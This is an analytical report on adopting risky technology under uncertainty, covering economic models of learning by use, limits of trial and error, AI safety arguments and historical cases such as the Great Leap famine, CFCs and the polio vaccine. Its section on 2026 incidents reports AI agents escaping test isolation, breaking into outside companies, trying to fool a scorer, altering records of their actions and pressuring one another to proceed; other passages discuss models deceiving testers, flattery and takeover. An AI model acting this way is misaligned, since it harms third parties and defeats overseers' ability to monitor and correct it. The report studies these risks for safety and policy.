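In this example, the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, and the second period is worth 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, full use is worth 1 − 3μ in each period, where μ is the chance of harm, so adoption is worthwhile if μ is below 33%.

Now suppose people learn from use and can stop. Full adoption in the first period shows for certain whether AI is harmful, and the planner continues only if it isn't:

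(1 − 3μ) + 0.9(1 − μ) = 1.9 − 3.9μ

This is positive if μ is below about 49%. At a 40% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second. A planner who could learn nothing would never adopt at these odds, but here the expected loss in the first period is worth accepting for what the planner learns.

If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopts in the first period has to keep using AI in the second, even if it proves harmful. Suppose the planner extends AI to the whole economy whenever no harm shows up. The value of starting with a share *x* is then

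0.9(1 − 3μ) + (1 − 1.2μ)*x* − 1.8μ*x*²

The last term is the loss from being trapped. It grows with the square of *x* because wider use makes the planner more likely to discover a harm and also leaves more of the economy unable to escape it. Full adoption is best if μ, the chance of harm, is below 20.8%. Above that, the best share is (1 − 1.2μ)/(3.6μ), or 59% when μ is 30%. At about 37.5%, even the best share is worth nothing, and the planner's best choice drops from 41% adoption to none.

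The table compares these choices with those of a planner who learns from laboratory work. In the last column, adoption is irreversible, and laboratory work during the first period would detect a harmful technology 80% of the time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
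| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the economy that should adopt in the first period. In the laboratory column, the planner who starts at 0% adopts fully in the second period if the laboratory finds nothing. When adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes an optimist more cautious (the 30% row) and can make a pessimist bolder (the 35% row), while laboratory learning only delays adoption. When adoption is reversible, laboratory learning does not change how much the planner should adopt in the first period, because the planner can adopt now and stop if the laboratory reports a problem.

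Gans's January 2024 draft gives different limits. For reversible adoption, it gives 90% instead of 49% because its formula has a wrong sign in the denominator. For irreversible adoption, it gives an upper limit of 42%, where a period without visible harm would still persuade the planner to expand, but the initial trial would no longer be worth running. The abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy* (Gans, 2025) states no limits, but it keeps the main conclusions that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and does so more when adoption is reversible. Both conclusions hold with the corrected figures.

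The conclusions apply less broadly to AI than they seem to, because a planner who can use a decent laboratory should prefer it when adoption is irreversible. At a 30% chance of harm, waiting for the laboratory is worth 0.52, while the best partial adoption is worth 0.28. The laboratory remains the better choice if it detects more than about 35% of harmful technologies. People who accept both models could therefore still disagree about whether to release a given AI system if they disagree about how good the tests are. Later research on how fast technology should spread, including *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), cites both models.

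### Pilots

Gans assumes that use in a tenth of the economy has only a one in ten chance of revealing a harm. A smaller trial would often reveal much more. For example, a hospital that tries an AI system on one ward may see most of what would go wrong on the others.

Suppose that irreversible adoption in a tenth of the economy would be certain to reveal any harm. At a 45% chance of harm, where the best choice in the table is no adoption, this trial is worth 0.38. A tenth of the economy is stuck with the technology if it is harmful, but everyone else can adopt it in the second period if it is safe. In *The right way to regulate AI*, a 2024 column in the Oman Observer, Gans himself recommends more small-scale experiments and efforts to make AI adoption easier to reverse.

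A small trial is attractive here only because it does little damage. If the first use of a harmful system did all the damage at once, and the damage were irreversible, a trial would do as much harm as full adoption and bring a fraction of the benefit. The limit would then return to 33%, as if there were nothing to learn. Even harmless small trials can be misleading about what happens at full scale.

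In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let the amount of information depend more flexibly on the size of the trial. In one version, a tiny sample is enough. They propose that a regulator decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must first test it on a limited number of users, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers tend to be more optimistic than society about the risks, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani similarly combine testing before approval with the option of withdrawing a product later if enough bad news arrives.

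Guerreiro and colleagues see a real example in Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. They describe its purpose as gathering information about risks before wider deployment. But their model allows a system's short-run effects to differ from its long-run effects, and uncertainty remains even after a successful test. A restricted release of a few months could miss a harm that takes years to develop.

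For a single company, a pilot can be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about danger. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install AI now, wait for better models, or run a pilot that teaches its staff how to use AI. The firm's yearly gain is its capability multiplied by the AI's quality. In the paper's example, capability starts at 0.8 and a full installation costs 2, so a firm that waits will install AI only if the AI's quality rises from 1 today to at least 2.5. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises capability to 1.2, which lowers the quality needed for a profitable installation to about 1.7.

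If Tewari's firm expects quality to reach 1.8 on average, the pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting is worth 0.014. Installing AI now loses 0.098 if the installed system can absorb only 20% of the later improvement, but it gains 0.358 and is the best choice if the system can absorb 80%. The pilot beats waiting only if the extra capability is worth more than the pilot costs, which rules out a polished demonstration that teaches the staff nothing they can use later.

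In Tewari's model, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, faster progress can be a reason to commit later. Tewari's firm risks being stuck with an outdated system, whereas their planner risks being stuck with a dangerous one. The most the firm can lose in a pilot is the 0.12 it paid (Tewari's numbers are illustrations, not estimates), and the model leaves out harm to anyone else. The model therefore supports small trials of AI within a business, but not trials of a system that might escape its developer's control. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and he discloses that it may hold investments affected by the paper's themes.

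### Which kind of learning a risk allows

Gans suggests that laboratory work is most informative when the process being studied works the same way outside the laboratory, as it usually does with medicines and building materials. Some AI risks are like this. For example, before anyone outside the company has access to a model, specialists can test whether it gives useful help with making a biological weapon. The instructions it produces will be the same whether ten people use it or ten million. The tests may miss something, but a developer who delays publishing the weights in order to run the tests can expect to learn by waiting.

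Other risks depend on how people respond. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which might make pupils' work harder to assess and discourage them from studying, but might also give each pupil a personal tutor. An experiment lasting a few weeks could show whether pupils use AI to do their homework, but it would show little about what they know at the end of their schooling or how teachers adapt. People can learn those things only if schools use the technology.

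Acemoglu and Lensman also use secondary education as an example, but their concern is that AI use there may be impossible to roll back once it is common, even if it turns out to harm learning. Together, the two concerns favour introducing AI in some schools but not others, so that results can be compared and some teachers still know the old methods.

Learning by use also has to happen before too many people depend on the technology. If use starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, a harm that takes five years to show up will be discovered when use has reached 32%. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) recalls that the chemist Thomas Midgley invented both the refrigerant freon and anti-knock petrol. Freon released the chemicals that enlarged the hole in the ozone layer, and the petrol caused lead pollution. Governments eventually forced a change to alternatives that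 cost more at the time, but only after the products had done widespread damage. In both cases, use revealed the harm while people could still switch.

Waiting and use may both give too little warning of an AI system that would take control from people as soon as it could succeed. Tests of weaker versions might reveal no problem, and the final version might behave well in tests because it was still under human control. Widespread use might also reveal no problem until the system took control, and by then nobody could use the information.

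A long safe record would be poor evidence against a disaster that is impossible until systems reach a certain level of capability. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equation, uneventful years are reassuring because a disaster could have happened in any of them. Before systems reach that level, λ is zero and μ doesn't fall, so someone who started with a 20% estimate should still hold it after two decades of harmless use.

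Waiting might still help if researchers used the time to make such a system safer or to invent a test that could expose it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) concludes that doing the safety research first isn't always best, because researchers might work faster with more capable models to study. But postponing the research leaves people less protected in the meantime. Until researchers have such a test, the developer has to decide using its existing estimate. With a benefit of 1 and damage of 3, as in the two-period example above, that means not launching if the chance of harm is above 33%.

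## When small trials do not predict the large step

A developer that doesn't trust its estimate of the danger can often run a small trial first. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI, its standard tests had looked good and the few users who tried the update in advance liked it, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Users complained soon after the full release, and OpenAI began restoring the old version after three days.

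Trial and error worked here because four conditions held: people noticed the mistake, they noticed it soon enough to change course, the damage was small enough to recover from, and the mistake appeared in ordinary use, which was what OpenAI needed to know about. Any of these conditions can fail for larger decisions about AI.

### How the conditions fail

People sometimes miss mistakes because they have unwittingly rewarded someone for hiding them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they stop the program from reporting others because that is easier. The dashboard improves while customers run into the same failures as before. Wentworth thinks developers do something similar when they train AI systems on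 human ratings. The training removes mistakes that raters catch and leaves those they overlook, so the remaining problems are harder to find.

One could object that organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. This answers the objection only if AI is much more dangerous than past technologies, which is the point in dispute.

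People can also miss a danger because they never thought to look for it. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works as promised, and its inventor shares the plans without asking whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing its power output would not reveal this danger. The inventor could ask an AI system what else to check, but would need to trust the answer or know enough physics to verify it.

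Even mistakes that become visible may do so too late to correct, and if one ends in ruin, nobody is left to learn from it. Leaded petrol did its damage over decades, so no short laboratory test would have shown it. The delay is usually shorter with AI, but Häggström notes that people kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after release. That is too late for a developer that has already published the weights.

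The remaining condition, that trials resemble the full decision, is hard to meet even for a careful developer. No finite set of tests can cover everything that millions of users will ask a model to do. Models can also alter their behaviour between test and deployment, which complicates safety testing, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

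Häggström concludes that such tests are circular and therefore, strictly speaking, useless. Testers can trust the results only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive them, but that is part of what they are trying to find out. That conclusion goes too far if testers have other evidence, such as the reasoning that many models write out before they act. But then a good result is only as reliable as that evidence.

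### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer has released 300 systems and none has caused a disaster. If each release carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of *n* harmless releases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on *p* by asking how large the risk could be before such a record became a less than 5% coincidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

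The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 releases the bound is about 1%.

Like the collider limits, this bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Someone who initially considered every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely would now put the chance of disaster at the next release at 1/302, or 0.33%. But the record doesn't rule out a risk of 1%, and at that level another 300 releases would have a 95% chance of including a disaster. The developer would need three million harmless releases to bring the bound down to one in a million.

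Engineers get around this problem by testing parts of a system separately. If a disaster can happen only when three safeguards all fail, 300 successful tests of each suggest that each fails less than about 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is at most about one in a million. Engineers can therefore learn a great deal from small trials about a disaster that has never happened, as long as nothing disables several safeguards at once.

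All of this also assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next system is capable enough to do something none of its predecessors could, and that it would then have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Even if the risk is otherwise at the 1% bound, most of the danger comes from the new capability:

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.9%

Another 300,000 harmless releases of the old kind would remove nearly all of the 0.9% but none of the 2%. The developer could reduce the 2% only by learning about the new system, for example from tests of its abilities or a theory of how they develop.

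The number of trials can also be smaller than it looks. A million people using the same model have a million chances to notice a rude answer, but together they provide only one trial of whether the training method produces systems that will eventually turn against their operators. A record free of outright ruin is also hard to interpret because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out for colliders, anyone who survives to look back will always find such a record.

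### When a single mistake may be permanent

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. It points out that most theories of machine learning assume a learner can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and keep what works. That approach suits a program that recommends films, but not a surgical robot, whose mistakes can do permanent harm.

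The usual aim in these theories is for the average number of mistakes per round to fall towards zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million achieves this, since its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if any one of those mistakes could be fatal, the falling average is no comfort. Plaut and his co-authors therefore measure success by the chance of getting through every round:

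P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened before, and *T* is the number of rounds. Small risks in each round add up, as they do over a long series of releases.

A learner that can find out about actions only by trying them can't be sure of doing well on this measure, because an untried action might be wonderful or fatal and the learner can't tell which in advance. If each untried action has an independent 10% chance of being fatal, a learner that tries ten of them has a 65% chance of disaster. A learner that tries none stays safe only if it already knows a safe action, and it never finds out whether the others are better.

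The problem becomes easier if the learner can ask for help. In the model, a mentor shows what they would do in the situation at hand, as a doctor might for a medical AI. The learner can then apply the advice to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice becomes less reliable only gradually as situations differ. If π(*x*′) is the mentor's action in situation *x*′, then using it in situation *x* instead of the mentor's own choice there changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

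*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

where *L* is a constant. If *L* is 0.001, advice from a situation two units away adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. Advice from 500 units away could add up to 50 points, so it offers very little assurance.

Even asking a mentor for help isn't always enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner that asks less and less often may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could always have avoided it. The result is better if the mentor follows a rule simple enough for a program to learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which means there is a limit on the number of mistakes that even the hardest sequence of examples can force on a good learner. In that case, the rate at which their algorithm asks for help and its total extra risk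 compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

The theorem supports keeping a human supervisor for tasks that people already know how to do safely. It helps less with a system more capable than its makers, because it only limits the learner's risk relative to the mentor's. If the mentor would run a 5% risk of catastrophe, the learner may run nearly 5% too, and no human mentor has experience of launching a superintelligence. The theorem also assumes that the learner follows the algorithm, so it does not cover a system that does not ask the mentor when the algorithm requires it.

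### One critical try, or many small steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI system operates at a level where it could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. Developers can practise repeatedly on weaker systems, but the lessons have to carry over to a system they have never been able to test at full strength. People have often solved hard technical problems after many failures, but Yudkowsky argues that a failure at this level would leave no one alive to learn from it and try again.

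In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for gradually deploying a series of increasingly capable systems, so that people and institutions had time to adapt and the company could learn from each one. One stated aim was to reduce the number of situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. OpenAI acknowledged that it might have to change this approach if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

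Both sides therefore want to avoid a single decisive trial, but they disagree about whether a series of small steps can replace it. Dividing a large step into small ones doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. Suppose a one-unit increase in capability carries a 0.1% risk of disaster and a ten-unit increase carries 1%. Ten one-unit steps also add up to about 1%. But if what developers learn from each step halves the risk of the next, the total is about 0.2%.

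If the danger begins abruptly at some level of capability, however, one of the ten steps has to cross that level. The developers may not know which step it will be, and the lessons from earlier steps may not help. Someone who expects gradual progress could answer that a system slightly above that level would be only slightly more capable than its predecessors, so people could use those predecessors to contain it. It might try to take control and fail, which would be a very useful warning. This is plausible if abilities improve together and several developers have comparable systems, but less plausible if a company's AI agents improve their successors faster than anyone can study them.

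Wentworth accepts that trial and error usually works, and thinks humanity would probably survive if it worked for alignment. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where it fails, though his argument doesn't include an estimate of how common those cases are. A critic can add that feedback is usually somewhere between perfect and absent, and that researchers can sometimes find small, testable versions of a problem that seems untestable. But even if trial and error failed in only one case in ten, that case could account for most of the risk.

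Some goals are hard to reach by trial and error even when nothing dangerous happens. Wentworth quotes an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An adviser can find out by experiment which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, since the result is easy to measure, but can't test in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a system until users approve of it may therefore be making it more persuasive without making it more helpful. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a mild case, and people noticed it because the flattery was so clumsy.

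### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents in these tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. They escaped these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

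For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents tried to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and went to great lengths to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

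People survived this mistake, and the damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and contained the intrusion and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. But the feedback was slow to reach OpenAI. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and in late May one team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not recognise the significance of this. They repaired the affected service, which also cleared the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

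Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and on 20 July OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

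| What happened | Began | Developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages | 12 May | 20 July (one team saw signs in late May) | 69 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude models broke into outside organisations | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |

In the most serious of the Claude cases, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software the model had published ran on 15 real systems. The three cases involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of them, and even a sample of 10,000 would probably have missed all six. The evidence had been available for months, but nobody had looked for it until Anthropic searched the whole set and found the six runs within a day.

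In the Claude cases, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration, and it treated real companies as part of the exercise. This also complicates the usual worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. One model, Mythos 5, reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. An older model, Opus 4.7, carried on even after recognising that the target was real, while the newest model stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

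It is less clear whether these trials predict how the models behave in ordinary use. Both companies had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incidents therefore exaggerate the danger from the product customers use. They may be a better guide to what would happen if someone stole the models' weights or a developer published them.

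They also show why it is risky to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. Because OpenAI's test was an internal evaluation, it ran without the monitors that read agents' reasoning, the usual instructions or the automatic review of risky actions. That left the isolation of the test environment, which the agents got through. Three safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together one time in a million if their failures were independent, but one time in a hundred if a single decision switched two of them off.

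Häggström had warned a year earlier that a developer can't test a model's safety without first deploying it to the testers. He was thinking of a system that manipulates the staff. In these incidents the models reached other companies instead, but his point still holds because the safety tests themselves were dangerous.

Asking for help also went wrong. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated because it recognised that attacking a real company was outside its task. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, which the first agent took as authorisation. In Plaut's model the learner knows who the mentor is and can rely on hearing from them, but an agent that accepts approval from anyone lacks that protection.

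The incident also provides evidence in favor of gradual deployment. The agents wrote down much of their reasoning, including doubts about whether the attack was allowed, and some refused to take part. OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim was made in hindsight, but it suggests that existing tools could have detected the problem. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training, so the incident affected its decisions.

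Other findings support Wentworth's view. Complex cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and OpenAI found that the training had then reinforced it. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and had some small-scale success in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A more capable system that was better at this could leave investigators with much less to read. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

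METR's account also has limits. The investigators covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that, while editing, it was conscious of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

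Together, the incidents are good evidence that developers can still get useful and survivable feedback from systems at this level, but not that the feedback will arrive in time. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to find these problems themselves, yet one learned of them weeks after its own staff had seen the first signs, and the other learned of them only because a competitor had gone public.

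### The evidence dilemma

Governments have even less of this evidence than the companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls their position an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that early-warning systems might make the dilemma less severe. Some of these require specific precautions once new evidence of a risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Without evidence either way, a developer can continue under the first kind of rule but has to stop under the second. The first kind would have helped OpenAI in May only if the team that saw the warning signs had been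 able to get them to someone who could act.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that calls for more evidence helped delay action and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. These examples are somewhat selective, because both risks turned out to be real. Examples of false alarms would make demanding more proof look wiser.

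Their main recommendation doesn't depend on the examples, though. Casper and colleagues say that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they set out 15 goals for this. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has nearly as much reason to support this as someone who fears the worst, provided that the burden is modest. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July illustrates the possible benefit. Within three days, Anthropic had found three incidents that it might otherwise have continued to miss.

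More reporting can't resolve the dilemma for a risk whose first clear sign would be the disaster itself. For that risk, governments have to decide how much indirect evidence is enough, and accept that such evidence (for example, weaker systems trying to evade their monitors) will never be conclusive.

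## Historical bets on untested systems and what feedback they had

In the twentieth century, governments and companies committed to new farming methods, chemicals and medicines on thin evidence. Five of these cases had very different outcomes. They also differed in how much people had tested beforehand, who could see the results, how soon harm appeared, whether anyone could undo it, and what people could have known at the time.

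### Grain in China and India

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and reach full communism within a few years. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) reports that nearly 99% of peasants had joined people's communes by the end of that year, with about 5,000 households in each. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that about 41 million workers, a fifth of the agricultural labour force, left farming between 1957 and 1958.

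Those who stayed had orders to farm in new ways. The *Eight-Point Charter of Agriculture (1958)* made close planting one of eight official measures for raising yields. According to Fourie's *What was the Great Leap Forward?*, the theory was that seeds of the same type would not compete with each other. Planners also believed that seeds planted up to two metres deep would grow stronger roots.

Side-by-side plots could have shown within one season that both ideas failed, provided somebody measured the harvest. Early results would have been misleading. According to an account from San José State University, seedlings live at first on food stored in the seed, so a crowded field germinates well and fails only when the plants have to feed from the soil.

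China had introduced collective farming in stages, starting with small mutual aid groups in 1952 and reaching almost all farm households by 1956. The widespread discontent that resulted was a warning, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, was among the leaders who wanted to slow down. Mao could have acted on the warning, but he punished those who passed it on, and in January 1958 he pressed Zhou into criticising himself for wanting to slow down.

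Local officials learned to report success. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September, the record claims were 64 tonnes per hectare for wheat and 453 for rice. A few years later, just over six tonnes per hectare was a very good yield for several Indian farmers who tried improved Mexican wheats.

All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their 1958 grain output, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. Shandong reported about four times what it had grown, so if the state had taken a quarter of the reported harvest, it would have taken all the grain. Leaders in Beijing worried about how to handle the apparent surplus, and Mao proposed sowing less grain. The sown area fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. In 1959 the state bought 10% more grain than in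 1958 and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes.

Fewer than one million people died of hunger in 1958, over four million in 1959 and over ten million in 1960. The central government began nationwide relief early in 1961, and deaths that year fell to about two million, although villages kept less grain per person than in any of the previous three years. Earlier relief could probably have saved millions of people.

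Scholars disagree about whether Beijing knew about the famine. Fan and colleagues infer what officials knew from how they allocated grain. Provincial officials were already returning more grain to hungry villages in 1959, but the central government did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Beijing had no independent way to check the reports. It had closed the private grain markets, so it could not see a shortage in rising prices. The press printed claims of miracle harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

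Zhou found documents that suggest otherwise. A telephone report from the party's central office, dated 25 April 1958, described severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. Later that year, Mao read a report on part of Yunnan province where nearly 24,000 people had died by mid-August. He called it a good report and said the province had learned its lesson. The provincial leader responsible later became minister of public security.

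Both accounts could be partly right, since leaders could know about starvation in particular places without grasping its scale. We also can't tell from the grain transfers whether the government was ignorant or indifferent, because a government that knew about the famine but put exports first would have shipped the grain in the same way. The difference matters for designing safeguards because an independent inspector can help when leaders don't know about a problem, but not when they read the inspector's report and carry on anyway.

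Estimates of deaths from the famine during China's Great Leap Forward range from about 16 million to 55 million. Schmalzer (2019), in *China's Great Leap Famine*, notes that scholars still dispute how much bad weather contributed, and that their answers tend to follow their views of socialism. The government eventually abandoned the campaign, but many survivors had lasting injuries. *Epigenetic legacy of early-life undernutrition* cites research that links hunger in early childhood to about eight million additional cases of depression in adulthood.

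India's bet on Mexican wheat began with only about 100 kg of seed, from four short-stemmed varieties, which reached the Indian Agricultural Research Institute in October 1963 (Damodaran, *The Village that Seeded Swaminathan's Green Revolution*). Swaminathan, who led the institute's work on the new wheat, writes in *Combating Hunger and Achieving Food Security* that the plan had been for about 100 kg of each variety. The institute sowed the seed at five sites, alongside local varieties for comparison. The breeding programme also had a record in Mexico, where average yields had doubled within seven years, according to CIMMYT, the wheat and maize research centre that continues the programme.

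Swaminathan wasn't satisfied with good results on research plots, so in June 1964 he proposed sowing the wheat in ordinary farmers' fields. According to Scroll.in, the ministry had refused him funds, partly because it had little faith in the seed. The farm trials went ahead in the 1964–65 season and produced the six-tonne harvests.

Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Agriculture Program in India, 1950s-1960s* records that an early set of wheat trial plots came up sparse, except for a few run by two scientists who had trained in Mexico and used the growing methods developed there. Anyone who judged the wheat by the typical plot might have rejected a good crop.

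In 1966 India ordered 18,000 tonnes of seed of new wheat varieties for more than $2.5 million, the world's largest seed purchase up to that time. The order put only a small share of the country's wheat crop at risk. At a typical 100 kg per hectare, it was enough to plant 180,000 hectares, less than 2% of the roughly 13 million on which India grew wheat. Even with the seed that Indian farms had multiplied themselves, the new varieties covered about 3% of the wheat area that winter.

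If the crop from the new seed had failed, farmers would have seen it within months and could have gone back to their old seed the next season. But a trial lasting a season or two would not have revealed slower harms, such as the drop in Punjab's groundwater caused by decades of intensive irrigated farming.

### Damage to the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), such as Freon, came into use around 1930 as refrigerants and later as propellants in spray cans. They don't burn and are barely toxic, so they seemed safer than the chemicals they replaced. But they are so stable that they can stay in the air for a century or more. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from that light.

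A trial in one city or country could not have revealed the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer, however long it ran, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere and leave no unexposed region for comparison. The first warning came from theory, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to the chemicals and published their argument in *Nature* in 1974. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, the argument met widespread scepticism. Manufacturers had begun studying the environmental effects of CFCs in 1972, and 19 companies eventually paid for at least $20 million of outside research.

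Measurements confirmed the danger eleven years later. British scientists reported in May 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by nearly 50% in a decade, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual loss across the whole layer. Nobody had predicted a hole over one continent, because the models left out chemistry that depends on the unusual conditions there. As with Castle Bravo, experts understood the basic danger but missed an important reaction.

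Governments agreed on the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the ozone hole became public. The Multilateral Fund's *The challenge* calls it the first major treaty to apply the precautionary principle, but the convention set no binding limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, set binding limits. CFC production in the United States and Europe ended in January 1996, according to a timeline from the University at Albany.

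Repairing the damage takes much longer. If a chemical lasts 100 years in the air on average, half of it is still there 69 years after the last release, since e^(−69/100) ≈ 0.5. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the latest official estimates. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. An updated assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

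### The polio vaccine

American researchers tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in a 1954 trial with about 1.8 million schoolchildren, more than 600,000 of whom had injections of either the vaccine or a placebo. On 12 April 1955, officials declared the vaccine safe and licensed it.

According to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, officials were hearing of new polio cases linked to the vaccine by 25 April. Investigators traced most of the defective doses to Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved manufacturers, and Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April. The surgeon general halted all polio vaccination on 8 May.

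The trial had used vaccine from two other companies, so it showed that Salk's design worked but not that every manufacturer could produce it safely. Dave Roos explains for History.com that in some of Cutter's batches, clumped proteins had protected the virus from the formaldehyde meant to kill it. According to CDC's *We Were There*, these batches had passed the required safety tests. But Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had found in 1954 that samples of Cutter's vaccine paralysed monkeys, and had warned her superiors.

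*The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributes over 250 polio cases to Cutter's vaccine. DocsTeach counts about 164 people paralysed and 10 dead, while Roos gives 11 deaths. About 200,000 children had received the defective vaccine, which implies roughly one paralysed person for every 1,200 children injected. This count includes relatives who caught the virus. At that rate, a trial of about 3,700 children using these batches would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem. The 1954 trial injected more than a hundred times as many children, but with vaccine from other batches.

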